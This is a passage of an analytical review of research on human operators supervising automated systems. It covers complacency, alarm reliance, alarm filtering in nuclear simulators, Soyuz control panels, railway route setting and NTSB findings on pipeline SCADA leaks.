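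The volunteers trusted the worse autopilot less and found it more demanding, but their minds wandered about as often with either one. Unrelated thoughts became more common over time, rising from 30% of the reports in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten. When their minds were wandering, the volunteers rated the task as less demanding and had smaller pupils, which Gouraud and colleagues interpret as a sign that they had disengaged from the task.

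The study had only 16 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of reliability. Still, the rise over 50 minutes is a reason not to rely too much on the good single-task results of 1993, which came from half-hour sessions. An operator on a quiet night shift also has few competing tasks, but the shift lasts many hours, during which attention can wander.

### Controlling the system or watching it

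Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether people detect changes and failures better when they control a system than when they watch it. Young found that people who watched a control system took two to five times as long to detect a change in its behaviour as people who were operating it. But in Ephrath's simulated landing task, people detected failures faster and missed fewer when an autopilot was flying the affected axis.

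Wickens and Kessel (1977) tried to find out why in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection of Dynamic System Failures*. Five student pilots either used a stick to keep a cursor on a moving target or watched an autopilot do it about as accurately. Occasionally, the control dynamics changed suddenly, so that the stick mainly set the cursor's acceleration instead of its speed. The students had six seconds to notice and press a trigger.

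The five students responded faster when they were in control than when they were watching, but they caught fewer of the changes within the six seconds. On average, they detected 48% of the changes when controlling and 69% when watching, with false alarms in 12% and 14% of the intervals without a change. Adding a second tracking task lowered the detection rates to 35–40% when controlling and 52–64% when watching. Wickens and Kessel used a measure of accuracy that combines detections and false alarms, and concluded that people in control were faster and only slightly less accurate.

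The researchers attributed the faster detection by people in control to the sense of touch and movement. A person with a hand on the stick starts to move it differently when the system changes, and can feel the difference. A later experiment by the same researchers, which Gawron reviews, did not support this explanation. They removed the stick's resistance, which should have made the change harder to feel, but detection did not get worse. Their later studies still found that people in control detected changes faster and were generally more accurate.

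In 1981, William Rouse suggested a way to reconcile the findings. Controlling a system helps people detect failures if it gives them useful cues and leaves them enough attention to use those cues. Otherwise it only adds work. The Illinois students had a fairly simple tracking task, while the people who did worse when in control were landing an aircraft.

On Rouse's account, operators of a large plant would gain little from taking over more of the control, because the effort would leave them less attention for watching. Making failures more conspicuous looks more promising. In a 1968 simulator study by Vreuls and colleagues, pilots on final approach missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot went dead, but only 5 of 216 in which it steered the aircraft slowly off course. Without a caution light, they took an average of 16 seconds to detect a dead autopilot and 7 seconds to detect a drifting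 one. The light reduced the number of misses.

Beringer and Harris found an even wider range of response times when they tested 24 pilots on simulated failures in 1997. The pilots responded to a violent roll within about five seconds, but took between 13 seconds and more than four minutes to respond when the instrument that shows the aircraft's attitude drifted slowly. These results support Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously.

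### Acting on an alarm and relying on silence

The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguishes two ways an operator can depend on an alarm system. Compliance is responding when the alarm sounds, and reliance is carrying on with other work when it is silent. An operator who responds to every alarm but never checks the gauges between alarms is high in both.

False alarms and misses should affect these behaviours differently. People who get false alarms learn that an alarm may mean nothing, so they respond more slowly or not at all. When alarms miss problems, people learn not to rely on silence, so they check the indicators more often and have less time for other work. Dixon and Wickens (2006) found roughly this pattern when people flew simulated drones, searched for targets and monitored the aircraft's systems with imperfect alerts.

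A later experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) showed that reliance and compliance are not fully separate. Students did a tracking task and monitored a system with an aid that was prone to either false alarms or misses. Misses seemed to reduce only reliance, but false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance, and they harmed overall performance more. Perhaps people who hear false alarms conclude that the whole device is poor and stop trusting its silence too.

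Kerstholt and Passenier's experiment with 39 maritime students, reviewed by Gawron, fits this explanation. The students diagnosed disturbances in a ship's systems. When some of the alarms were false, they checked the automated systems more often. They also took longer to solve problems, partly because they dealt with them one after another.

People may learn less from an aid's misses in practice than they do in the laboratory, because they can only learn from a miss if they find out about it. In most of these experiments, the raw indicators were on the screen, so participants could discover the aid's misses. Operators whose supervisory layer hides the indicators may not find out about a miss, and then they have no reason to rely on the layer any less.

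### How well people use an imperfect alarm

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System operator response to warnings of danger*, had people respond to warnings while they worked on a tracking task. People took longer to respond when a smaller share of the warnings were correct. This can be sensible, since finishing a useful job before attending to a probable false alarm usually does no harm. But delaying the response to a gas leak alarm may be as harmful as ignoring it.

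Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students alarms of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About nine in ten students roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, a pattern called probability matching. Probability matching is a bad policy when faults are rare and serious. If 9% of alarms are real and an operator investigates a random 9% of all alarms, the operator will find, on average, only 9% of the real faults that the alarm detected.

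Operators often have their own evidence of whether a fault is present, and ideally they would combine it with the alarm. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, tested how well people do this. Participants judged whether an image of coloured dots was mostly blue or mostly orange, with or without advice from an aid that was right 93% of the time. The researchers compared the results with seven mathematical models of how a participant's judgement might be combined with the aid's. Participants' performance was closest to the two least efficient models and well below the ideal.

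An invented example shows how much this can hurt performance. Suppose that blue and orange images are equally common, and that a person whose evidence follows normal distributions would be right 84% of the time without help.

| How the person uses an aid that is right 93% of the time | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 84% |
| Tosses a coin whenever they disagree with it | 89% |
| Always follows it | 93% |
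| Overrules it only when their own evidence is very strong | 95% |

A person who overrules the aid too readily does worse than one who always follows it. Using the aid ideally is better than always following it by only about two percentage points. But that gain comes from catching the aid's mistakes, which is the reason for having an operator, and a person who always follows the aid catches none of them.

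### Does missing a failure prove complacency?

Moray and Inagaki, in *Attention and complacency* (2000), objected that missed failures do not prove that people were complacent, because even an ideal monitor misses some. Suppose a malfunction shows on a gauge for ten seconds, but a person's other tasks are important enough that it is best to check the gauge only every 20 seconds. Someone who follows this schedule will miss half of the malfunctions. To call a person complacent, a researcher must know how often they should have looked, and the 1993 detection rates do not show that.

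In response, some researchers recorded where people looked. Bagheri and Jamieson used an eye tracker with a task like the one from 1993. Gouraud and colleagues list this work among several studies in which people looked at the raw information less often when automation did the task than when they did it by hand. Merritt and colleagues describe similar findings, including one study in which operators who missed the automation's errors had looked less at the relevant part of the screen than those who caught them. These studies show that people paid less attention to the automated task, but not that they paid too little.

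*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* provides the missing standard, at least for one flight simulation. Its model describes the best way to divide looks among the tasks and scores each participant's actual strategy. The paper also applies the model to earlier data, in which people with constant, highly reliable automation scored worse and so were complacent by this standard.

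This conclusion depends on the penalties the model assigns to looking at a gauge and to missing a fault. In the model, the best strategy is the same whatever the automation's reliability. This is surprising, because looking at a gauge would seem to be less useful when the automation almost never misses a fault. Different penalties might produce a different best strategy, and some of the same participants might then count as sensible.

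Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) measured checking more directly. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults, and could verify each diagnosis by looking up certain readings. They looked up too few to verify the diagnoses properly, and those who accepted a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked the least. Full verification is a clear but strict standard, since checking everything takes time away from other work.

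Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people direct their attention. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a wrong recommendation from an aid or to do nothing because the aid is silent. As Merritt and colleagues summarize the review, people who have both manual and automated tasks tend to favour the manual ones. This may be rational when the automation is very reliable, but it can still delay or prevent the discovery of an error.

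The review thus accepts part of Moray and Inagaki's point, and the rest of the dispute matters mostly for choosing a remedy. Training might help if people check too little. But if they miss failures while dividing their attention as well as anyone could, more training won't help, and designers must reduce the competing work or make failures easier to see. The sampling model and the diagnosis experiment both suggest that some people check too little, but neither gives a checking rate that engineers could use in a real control room.

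### Remedies that researchers have tested

One remedy is to give the task back to the person from time to time. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues discuss the general idea, called adaptive automation, in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*. The automation's share of the work changes during operation, in the hope of keeping the benefits of automation while reducing its drawbacks.

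Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, compared two ways of deciding when to return an automated task to the person. One used a model to predict when the person's monitoring would have become poor, and the other used the person's actual performance. Both improved monitoring of the automation.

*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer-simulated network of simple units that learns from experience. The network reproduces the basic complacency effect, the effect of variable reliability, and the benefit of returning control at intervals. Because it has no attitude towards machines, the pattern can arise from learning alone, without laziness or carelessness. The match does not prove that people learn in the same way.

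Returning the task to the operator works only if the operator can do it, so a control room could not hand back all the monitoring of a power grid. It could return one subsystem at a time, but the operator would then have less attention for the rest. The experiments do not show whether practice on one subsystem would make the operator more watchful over the others.

Exposing people to failures in training also helps. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, some participants saw the aid make wrong diagnoses during training, while others only heard that it could be wrong. Those who had seen the failures later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, however, concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Both findings can be true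 if training helps only when it includes actual failures, and even then reduces the problem without removing it.

Explaining the automation may also help. Merritt and colleagues report that complacency is more likely when people get no explanation for an aid's behaviour. Explanations would be a simple remedy for known weaknesses in a supervisory layer, such as a data link that fails in storms, but they can't help with weaknesses nobody knows about.

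An alarm can also show how likely a fault is. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested likelihood alarms, which used colours or spoken words to show the probability of a signal. The participants were also doing a tracking task. The researchers concluded that these alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to the load. In another dual-task experiment, Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) found that people trusted likelihood alarms more than ordinary ones, complied with them more and did better on both tasks when using them.

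However, Bartlett and McCarley found no clear advantage when their aid gave graded advice on the coloured dots instead of a simple answer. The difference may come from the tasks. Their participants made one judgement at a time, while a person with two tasks also has to decide which alarms are worth an interruption, and a stated likelihood helps with that decision. If so, likelihood alarms are best suited to busy operators, and designers should not expect them to make diagnosis much more accurate.

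Designers can also make the person take part in the diagnosis. In a second experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier, 30 maritime students used either a fully automatic diagnostic system or an interactive one that required them to enter values from the affected subsystems. Both systems gave the same advice, but students with the automatic one took more incorrect actions. When the researchers removed the systems, students who had used the interactive one solved problems in a more structured way. Because entering values takes time, this approach is better suited to diagnosing a fault after an alarm than to watching for faults.

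Selecting less complacent people has much weaker support. Merritt and colleagues wrote a questionnaire on attitudes to monitoring and gave it to 475 people online. The scores correlated at −0.42 with complacency, but the researchers measured complacency by asking respondents how often they would check automation in imagined situations, not by observing them monitor it.

### Students and frequent failures

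Many of the participants in these experiments were students or other volunteers with little practice at the task. In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts too, but its degree may well differ. In the figures Gawron gives, pilots did better with the automation than other participants but still missed more than 40% of the malfunctions. A plant manager therefore cannot use percentages from students to predict how many failures a trained crew would miss. Students also risk nothing by missing a simulated fault, and they work alone, whereas an operator may have colleagues who notice a fault the operator misses.

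The frequency of failures is harder to make realistic. Even the better autopilot in the drone experiment made five errors in 50 minutes. A supervisory layer that failed silently once in five years would fail about 260,000 times less often. An operator working 1,800 hours a year would be on duty at the start of such a failure about once every 24 years.

Participants who have already seen several failures expect more, so they have a reason to keep checking. Real operators have less reason to check, so the experiments may overestimate how many failures operators would catch. But experimenters often choose competing tasks to keep participants busy, which may make participants miss more failures than an operator on a quiet shift would. Laboratory experiments alone cannot show which effect is larger. The findings on false alarms probably apply more directly to control rooms, because false alarms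 are common there too and operators have plenty of chances to learn from them.

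## What simulator studies with trained operators found about filtered displays

In a plant simulator, a computer model of the plant drives a full set of displays and controls, and a trained crew deals with faults that researchers introduce. Trained operators might use a filter better than students do, or they might know the plant so well that they hardly need one. Much of the evidence comes from nuclear power, where engineers worked on better alarm systems after the Three Mile Island accident.

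### Six nuclear crews at Halden

One of the most careful tests appears in the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000). Six crews, each with a reactor operator and a turbine operator, worked in a full-scale simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. The simulator modelled their own plant, so they knew how the process behaved. Many earlier studies had changed the display and the filtering together, and nobody could tell which had made the difference. The Halden researchers varied three features separately:

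- The amount of filtering. At the first level, the crews saw every alarm. At the second, the layer removed nuisance alarms, such as a low-pressure alarm that is normal during startup, which cut the number of alarms by about 50%. At the third, it also removed redundant alarms, such as a low-flow alarm that merely follows from a stopped pump, which cut the number by about 75%.
- The display. Alarms appeared on tiles with fixed positions, on tiles combined with a list of messages, or inside the diagrams of the process.
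- Access to the removed alarms. The layer either kept them off the screen until an operator asked for them or moved them to a separate low-priority list.

The researchers combined these features into eight conditions, and each crew handled one simple and one complex scenario under each condition. All the crews detected the disturbances and handled them effectively. The features had few significant effects on the plant or on the crews' performance, workload or situation awareness (their grasp of what the plant was doing). The effects that did appear mostly depended on the complexity of the scenario.

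The researchers considered and rejected the possibility that flaws in the experiment had hidden real differences. They concluded that all the alarm systems were well designed, that the other displays supplied plenty of information, and that the crews changed how they gathered information to suit each design. Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays* reports a similar result from an industrial trial, in which a display's effectiveness could depend on how operators responded to its alarms.

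This explanation is plausible, but six crews is a small sample. If the filter made no difference, results from at least five of the six crews would still favour the same one of two displays about 22% of the time by chance. The crews also did so well that a filter had hardly any failures to prevent. The safest reading is that good crews with good displays could manage without filtering in these scenarios, and that losing three-quarters of the alarms did them no visible harm. A plant with a poor alarm system might benefit much more from filtering.

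### What operators liked

The operators' opinions differed more between designs than their performance did. They clearly preferred the most filtering, because it made the important alarms easier to find and understand. When they assessed the alarms that the rules had removed, they found no important ones in any of the sixteen scenarios.

However, the operators did not want the removed alarms to disappear completely, since they might need them to confirm an event. They preferred a list they could call up. A permanent low-priority list held little of use, and they worried that someone might mistake it for the main one.

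Early in a disturbance, the operators preferred tiles, which showed at a glance which alarms were active and where in the plant. Later they preferred the message list, because it gave the order of the alarms and the values behind them. One operator opposed adding unfiltered alarms to the process diagrams because they would make the diagrams too crowded, but favoured adding alarms at the highest level of filtering. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggests that the best design might combine tiles, lists and diagrams.

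Operators can like a filter that doesn't measurably improve their performance, as three did in an earlier study by Fujita and Sanquist, which the same report reviews. The Halden researchers thought operators' ratings might be more sensitive than plant performance because the questions were about the alarms specifically, whereas plant performance reflects everything a crew does. Operators' opinions are useful for finding flaws, such as a diagram that didn't show whether a reading was too high or too low, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many faults a filter would help a crew catch.

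### Finding a second fault

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission also reviews earlier simulator studies, which gave mixed results. In 1982, Marshall tested a Halden filter called HALO (Handling Alarms with Logic) on students viewing static displays. Filtering made their diagnoses more accurate for some disturbances but no faster.

Baker and colleagues then tested HALO on seven two-person crews in 12 dynamic scenarios. The crews detected 81% of events that came early in a scenario but only 51% of those that came late, when many alarms were already active. Filtering out half of the alarms hardly changed these results. Baker and colleagues also changed the form of the display in some conditions, so their study can't isolate the effect of filtering. But the result gives reason to doubt that Marshall's finding applies to trained crews in a changing plant.

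Fujita's study of nine three-person crews was more encouraging. It tested a Japanese system that used colour to separate alarms that needed action from cautions and routine status signals. The crews identified the first fault no faster with this system, but they found a second fault significantly faster in three of four scenarios and took control action sooner in two of the four. Fujita concluded that the system made crews less likely to fixate on the first fault.

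Fink and colleagues found a related benefit when they tested 15 licensed operators on a simulator of the alarm system alone. Many alarms sound routinely after a reactor and its turbine shut down. Suppressing these alarms halved the number of unusual alarms that operators missed, compared with a typical tile display. One operator objected that the timing of the normal alarms helps a crew understand what is happening.

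A filter can help most when the consequences of one fault could hide the first sign of another. Two studies found this benefit, but the HALO work did not. The reviewers suggest that differences in the scenarios, the filtering rules or the rest of the control room might explain the disagreement.

### Floods of alarms

If filtering mainly helps when alarms hide one another, it should make little difference when there are few alarms. Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* describes an experiment in which students performed almost identically with anywhere from one to ten alarms in ten minutes. At 20 alarms, their performance fell significantly, but it was about 40% better when the display grouped the alarms by priority.

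Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, found a similar pattern in a simulated formaldehyde plant. They recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering with some staff, and analysed the results of 87. The participants understood the process but were not professional operators. One group saw all the alarms, and a second had a system that filtered out non-critical ones. A third had the same filter and read its procedures on a screen instead of on paper. A fourth also had an artificial intelligence (AI) system that detected faults early and listed the steps for recovery.

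In two scenarios without a flood of alarms, filtering made little difference. In the third, a cooling failure threatened to overheat the reactor and set off many alarms. There, the group with filtering made significantly fewer errors than the group without it.

In this scenario, "response time" measures how long people held off the overheating, so the filtered group's longer time is better, although Amazu and colleagues treat it as a drawback. They also credit the unfiltered group with higher accuracy, but they measured accuracy as a squared error, so a higher score may mean larger mistakes.

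The AI system helped people react and recover faster in the first two scenarios. In the flood, when people most needed help, it made no significant difference to errors.

The same team tried to predict from the simulator's logs whether a person would succeed. Their best model was a Bayesian network, which calculates the probability of an outcome from several related observations. It classified 89.5% of test cases correctly and recognised 78% of the failures. Always predicting success would have classified about 72% of the test cases correctly. The number of alarms was the most informative observation, followed by the scenario. How quickly people first switched to manual control had no predictive value.

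Such a model could in principle warn a supervisor that an operator is struggling. But the alarm count covers the whole scenario, including alarms that sounded because the operator was already failing. In the flood scenario, reaching the reactor's highest temperature alarm counted as an error, and that alarm also added to the count. The model therefore partly detects failures that have already happened. A fair test of early warning would use only the first few minutes of each log.

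The team's models also give different results for which support works best in a flood. The Bayesian network gives a 52% chance of success with filtering and paper procedures, and 31% when the AI system is added. A simpler statistical model, logistic regression, reverses the order, giving 38% without the AI system and 45% with it, so neither ranking is a good basis for choosing equipment.

### The work of operating the display

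Filtering reduces what operators have to read, but retrieving what the filter has removed takes work. In *The Effects of Interface Management Tasks on Crew Performance and Safety*, a report completed for the Commission in 2002, O'Hara, Brown and colleagues call this work interface management. It covers actions on the interface rather than the plant, such as finding a display or arranging windows. In older control rooms, operators walked along panels where every instrument had a fixed place. A computer-based control room may have thousands of displays, but operators can see only a few at once.

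O'Hara and colleagues found evidence of two harmful effects. Managing the interface takes attention away from the process, so operators do their main task less well. When operators are very busy, they avoid managing the interface, so they may never retrieve information they need. The Halden crews showed the second effect. They were reluctant to scroll through the alarm list and often gave up on it when their workload rose.

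The evidence comes from published research, interviews with experts in many industries, scenario walk-throughs at seven process control facilities, and two simulator studies. Because these sources are different, the effects are unlikely to come from one odd experiment. However, interviews and walk-throughs can't show how often the effects lead to a missed fault, and O'Hara and colleagues describe the harm to safety as potential.

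*Advancing maritime technology* (2024) shows how the first effect can arise. In the study, 16 marine engineers monitored a simulated ship's engine room on two displays, one that showed every reading and one that showed only the important ones unless they clicked to see the rest in a pop-up box. Each scenario lasted nine and a half minutes and contained two faults. Every fault changed at least one reading visible on both displays, so nobody had to click to detect it.

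In the two easier scenarios, the type of display made no significant difference to fault detection or response speed. In the two harder ones, engineers with the click-to-open display detected fewer faults and responded more slowly. They also understood the state of the engine less well and found that the task demanded more attention.

Most of the engineers clicked constantly, and their attention stayed near the cursor. The researchers had expected them to click occasionally, when the main readings were unclear. All the engineers attended to the relevant readings at least once while a fault was developing, but they did not always notice that the readings had changed.

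This is evidence against putting details behind clicks more than against filtering itself. The full display wasn't overwhelming to begin with, since nine engineers called the amount of information adequate and only one mentioned overload. Participants also had only ten minutes to get used to the displays, and might click less with practice. The researchers used the results to identify which scenarios were harder, and those scenarios contained different faults from the easier ones, so the click-to-open display may be bad for certain faults rather than for difficult work in general.

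### Compressed panels on Soyuz

Soviet spacecraft designers had faced the same problem decades earlier. *Analysis and Synthesis of a Subsystem of the Manual Control Loop* (Tyapchenko, 2013) describes the control panels of the Soyuz-7K spacecraft, on which Tyapchenko led research. Each of the two panels had 16 buttons for choosing a system and a single row of lights for the units in that system. Each system had up to 16 units, so one row could replace up to 256 lights. This saved weight, wiring and power, but the crew could see only one system at a time.

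To check that everything was in the right state, a cosmonaut had to press the system buttons one after another. In ground tests, these checks made up 61% of all operations on the right-hand panel. Tyapchenko compared this compressed panel with one of the same capacity that showed all the lights at once. The compressed panel raised the operator's load by a factor of 1.2 to 1.3 in checking runs and two to three when the automatic system was in control. Work in a training simulator in 1970 and 1973 confirmed the findings.

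The increase was largest when the cosmonaut only had to watch. A person monitoring automation has to look everywhere, because they haven't issued a command and so don't know which system to look at next. When operators performed set tasks, however, their response times on the two kinds of panel did not differ significantly, so a designer who measured only speed would have missed the extra work.

Tyapchenko gives no number of operators, so the figures are best taken as rough. Operators also preferred the uncompressed panels partly because they were used to them. Cosmonauts who had trained in 1971 and 1972 made fewer checks in 1973, which Tyapchenko attributes to growing trust in the panels. The drop might also have been the start of complacency, and we can't tell which from a count of checks.

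The Soyuz-7K panel hid information without signaling when operators should look for it. The designers went back to showing all the lights on the next Soyuz models and the Mir space station. Tyapchenko's own remedy for compressed panels was to signal any change in a unit's status, so that operators would not have to search for it.

### Showing what has changed

A signal that marks changes is most useful to someone who has been looking elsewhere. In *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*, Van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018) tested such an aid in a simulation of a vessel that automatically holds its position at sea. Experienced operators were hard to recruit, so the participants were 22 students who had learned the rules beforehand. Two experienced operators checked that the scenarios were realistic.

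The students watched nine values, such as wind strength and thruster power. The aid put an arrow beside any value that had risen or fallen markedly. In half of the scenarios, the students turned to another task for about two minutes while the values changed. A loud alarm then sounded, and the students had to assess the situation and choose one of six responses, from "OK" to "Detach".

| Condition | Correct responses | Time for a correct response | Mental effort (0–150) |
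|---|---|---|---|
| Uninterrupted, without the aid | 80% | 14.6 s | 49.6 |
| Uninterrupted, with the aid | 70% | 14.8 s | 52.7 |
| Interrupted, without the aid | 58% | 26.4 s | 78.6 |
| Interrupted, with the aid | 78% | 23.9 s | 67.3 |

After an interruption, the aid brought accuracy almost back to the uninterrupted level and reduced mental effort. It improved speed much less, cutting 2.5 seconds from a delay of nearly 12 seconds. Van der Kleij and colleagues suggest that the aid showed people what had changed but didn't help them remember what they had been doing.

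The aid did not help students who had been watching all along. Their accuracy fell from 80% to 70% with the aid, but the drop was not statistically significant. Van der Kleij and colleagues write that the aid increased these students' workload, but the difference is only about three points, and they report no direct test of it. The students complained that the arrows distracted them. It may be better to show the arrows only when an operator returns to the screen, although the experiment did not test this.

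The loud alarm drew everyone's attention back at the right moment, so the results show how well people catch up after an alarm, but not whether arrows would help an operator notice a fault that sets off no alarm.

### What a simulator leaves out

As in the laboratory, people in a simulator meet far more faults than they would at work. Each Halden crew went through 16 test scenarios, and each marine engineer faced eight faults in 38 minutes. An operator in a well-run plant may go months without a serious fault, longer than any simulator session. At a rate of one serious fault every six months, researchers would need 15 years of simulated shifts to see 30 responses.

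Comparisons between displays should apply to daily use better than the detection rates and response times themselves, because the operators were alert with every display they tested. The ranking could still change with time. An operator may check the list of suppressed alarms in every test scenario but stop opening it after a year of finding nothing useful there.

These studies also did not set out to test what happens when the filter stops working. Researchers could fairly easily add a filter failure to a simulator scenario, but the crews would again be expecting trouble.

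Scenarios also include only faults somebody has thought of. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns that designers cannot anticipate every disturbance, so a suppressed alarm may matter. The Halden operators found nothing important among the removed alarms, but they could judge only the sixteen scenarios the researchers had prepared.

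## What observation and audits of working control rooms found

Researchers have sat with operators in working control rooms and recorded what they do. These operators have often relied on the same supervisory layer for years, and they don't expect a researcher to break it. Regulators have inspected the layers themselves and examined their role in accidents.

### Nuclear operators in normal operation

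According to Roth in *Finishing the Interface Design*, people accept that monitoring a nuclear plant in an emergency is an active search, but they commonly assume that normal operation is placid. Operators would then stare at steady readings for hours and face the vigilance problem that Bainbridge described.

*There Is More to Monitoring a Nuclear Power Plant than Meets the Eye* (Mumaw, Roth and colleagues, 2000) reports field studies at two nuclear plants with different control room interfaces. Much the same things made monitoring difficult at both plants. Operators struggled to pick out the signals that mattered from a noisy background and follow them up, but had little trouble detecting faint signals against a quiet one.

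Nuisance alarms are part of that noise. Some plant equipment is nearly always out of service for testing or repair, and an alarm system designed for a fully running plant will report it as faulty. To read such an alarm correctly, an operator has to know, for example, that a colleague shut a pump down that morning, which the alarm panel may not show.

The operators coped by making important readings stand out, reducing meaningless changes on the displays, and creating their own reminders and temporary alarms. For example, if a tank takes 40 minutes to fill and its built-in alarm sounds only when it is nearly overflowing, an operator can set a temporary alarm at 80% and do other work in the meantime.

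In effect, the operator has added a small piece to the supervisory layer to suit a task its designers didn't plan for. This is useful, but if the operator makes the temporary alarm by moving the limit of an existing one and forgets to move it back, the next shift will be using a layer that no longer works as its designers intended.

Participants in most laboratory experiments can't adapt their displays like this, so the experiments may underestimate what skilled operators can do. But the field studies describe how operators monitor and don't show how many faults the reminders and temporary alarms helped them catch.

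### Railway signallers and automatic route setting

British railway signallers supervise the Automated Route Setting system, which uses the timetable to set each train's route and determines which late train goes first. They step in when they disagree with its choices, but it does not show them which route it will set next. They can switch it off for one section of track or set a route before it does.

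In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) studied 21 signallers, each with at least five years' experience of the system. A researcher watched them in 24 sessions of 90 minutes at eight workstations and recorded their activity every five seconds.

| Activity | Average share of time | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 48% | 16% | 73% |
| Quiet time | 22% | 4% | 66% |
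| Planning | 11% | 3% | 23% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1% | 19% |
| Communicating | 8% | 0.4% | 21% |

Quiet time covers everything unrelated to signalling, such as reading a newspaper or making tea. It varied widely, even between signallers who handled nearly the same trains at the same workstation. But nobody stayed away from a workstation for more than three minutes, and the longest quiet spell at a desk was 4 minutes 35 seconds.

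The signallers sometimes sat up and scanned the screens, typically for 13 seconds at a time, and sometimes sat back and watched for about 27 seconds. They often intervened straight after sitting back, so they must still have been taking something in. Balfe and colleagues suggest that switching between the two is a sensible way for experts to save effort. If so, an operator who looks relaxed is not necessarily complacent.

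After each session, the signallers rated 19 statements about the system. They all agreed that it performed well in normal running, and they disagreed strongly that it performed well during disruption. Balfe and colleagues then compared the eight signallers who had intervened least with the five who had intervened most. The first group were more likely to say they understood how the system worked and why it made its decisions. They also gave higher ratings for its feedback and their overall trust in it. The two groups differed on only one of the six statements about reliability and competence: "I can rely on ARS to function as it is supposed to".

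The two groups differed on seven of the 19 statements, where chance alone would produce about one, so the difference between them is probably real. It is less clear that understanding matters more than reliability. Laboratory researchers vary the automation's reliability and observe the effect on people's behaviour, but the signallers all used the same kind of system, which was reliable for everyone, so differences in reliability can't explain why they differed. Their opinions of their own understanding did vary, but nobody tested how well they understood the system.

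The grouping of signallers by how much they intervene is also weakly supported. Balfe and colleagues observed one signaller twice at the same workstation, on two days when everything was reportedly running smoothly, and he intervened far more on one day than on the other. They classified most of the others from a single session.

Signallers with more quiet time were more likely to find the system easy to understand and to believe that it was right when they were unsure. Balfe and colleagues suggest this could lead to complacency, because people who understand automation well may be happier to leave it unwatched. But the groups with high and low quiet time differed on only two statements, which is not far from what chance would produce.

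The study couldn't show whether any of these signallers watched too little. Nothing went wrong in 13 of the 24 sessions, and only three had more than minor problems. The sessions totalled 36 hours. A failure that happens once a year at a workstation has about a 0.4% chance of occurring in that time, so an observer is very unlikely to see how a relaxed signaller and a watchful one respond to it. The observer's presence may also have changed what she saw, and time spent chatting with her counted as quiet time.

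### The safety parameter display

After the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required every nuclear plant in the country to install a summary display. *Safety Parameter Display Systems*, a ten-year retrospective, dates the order to November 1980 and its clarification to December 1982. The display was meant to help operators determine the plant's safety status "rapidly and reliably".

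The clarification asked for a concise display that covers five functions:

- control of the nuclear reaction
- cooling of the core
- integrity of the reactor coolant system
- control of radioactivity
- conditions in the containment building

Each function has many indicators. Without a display that summarizes them, an operator checking whether the core is being cooled would have to combine temperatures, pressures, flows and levels from different parts of the panel. At Three Mile Island, the crew had to do this while the alarms were sounding.

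The Commission also told plants to train operators to handle accidents with and without the display. It planned for the display's failure from the start, which few of the designers in Bainbridge's account seem to have done. But the training helps only if operators know that the display has failed.

In 1989 the Commission published NUREG-1342, a status report on how the plants had carried out the order. The problems it described included unreliable systems and misleading displays. Partlow, an associate director at the Commission, sent the report and a checklist to the plants' licensees.

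A misleading display is usually worse than a blank one. If the screen goes blank, the operator loses some time and returns to the ordinary instruments, but nothing prompts the operator to do this when the display is misleading. Suppose a display shows the average of three temperature sensors. Two read 300 degrees, and the third has failed and reads zero. The display shows 200 degrees, which is a third too low but looks plausible. Software that compares the readings before averaging them could reject the failed sensor, or at least mark the result as doubtful.

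The display supplements the control panel, so operators can check it against the instruments if they have the time and a reason to. The same defects would be more dangerous in a control room where the summary is the only view. The NUREG-1342 audit is good evidence that such summaries can be poor even when a regulator orders them and every plant knows why. But it compared displays with requirements, and a display that fails a requirement hasn't necessarily led a crew to a wrong decision, so the audit tells us little about how much harm the poor displays did.

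### Pipeline control centres

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, studied pipeline controllers' screens and the systems behind them because several leaks had gone undetected after signs of them appeared on the screens. These supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems collect readings from sensors along the pipeline and display them at a remote site, where controllers can also operate valves and pumps.

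The NTSB's *Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA) in Liquid Pipelines*, adopted in November 2005, reviewed the 13 hazardous liquid pipeline accidents that the Board investigated between April 1992 and October 2004. In ten of them, some aspect of the SCADA system made the accident more severe. The main problem was the delay between a controller recognising a leak and starting to respond.

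NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2005), a letter reporting the Board's findings to the pipeline regulator, shows how such delays arise. Near Winchester, Kentucky, the leak detection system picked up a leak within a minute, but the controllers didn't shut down the line until two hours after the first alarm. Near Gramercy, Louisiana, an alarm indicated that more liquid was entering the pipeline than leaving it. It appeared 11 seconds after one alarm and 4 seconds before another, and the controller misinterpreted it because he didn't read it to the end. He reacted an hour later, when the same kind of alarm appeared alone.

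The Gramercy controller also said he always saw certain leak alarms when he adjusted that part of the line. In another accident, at Kingman, the controller saw a pressure alarm and waited for the pressure to return to normal, as it had in the past. Both men had learned from experience that these alarms usually meant nothing, much as people do in laboratory experiments with false alarms.

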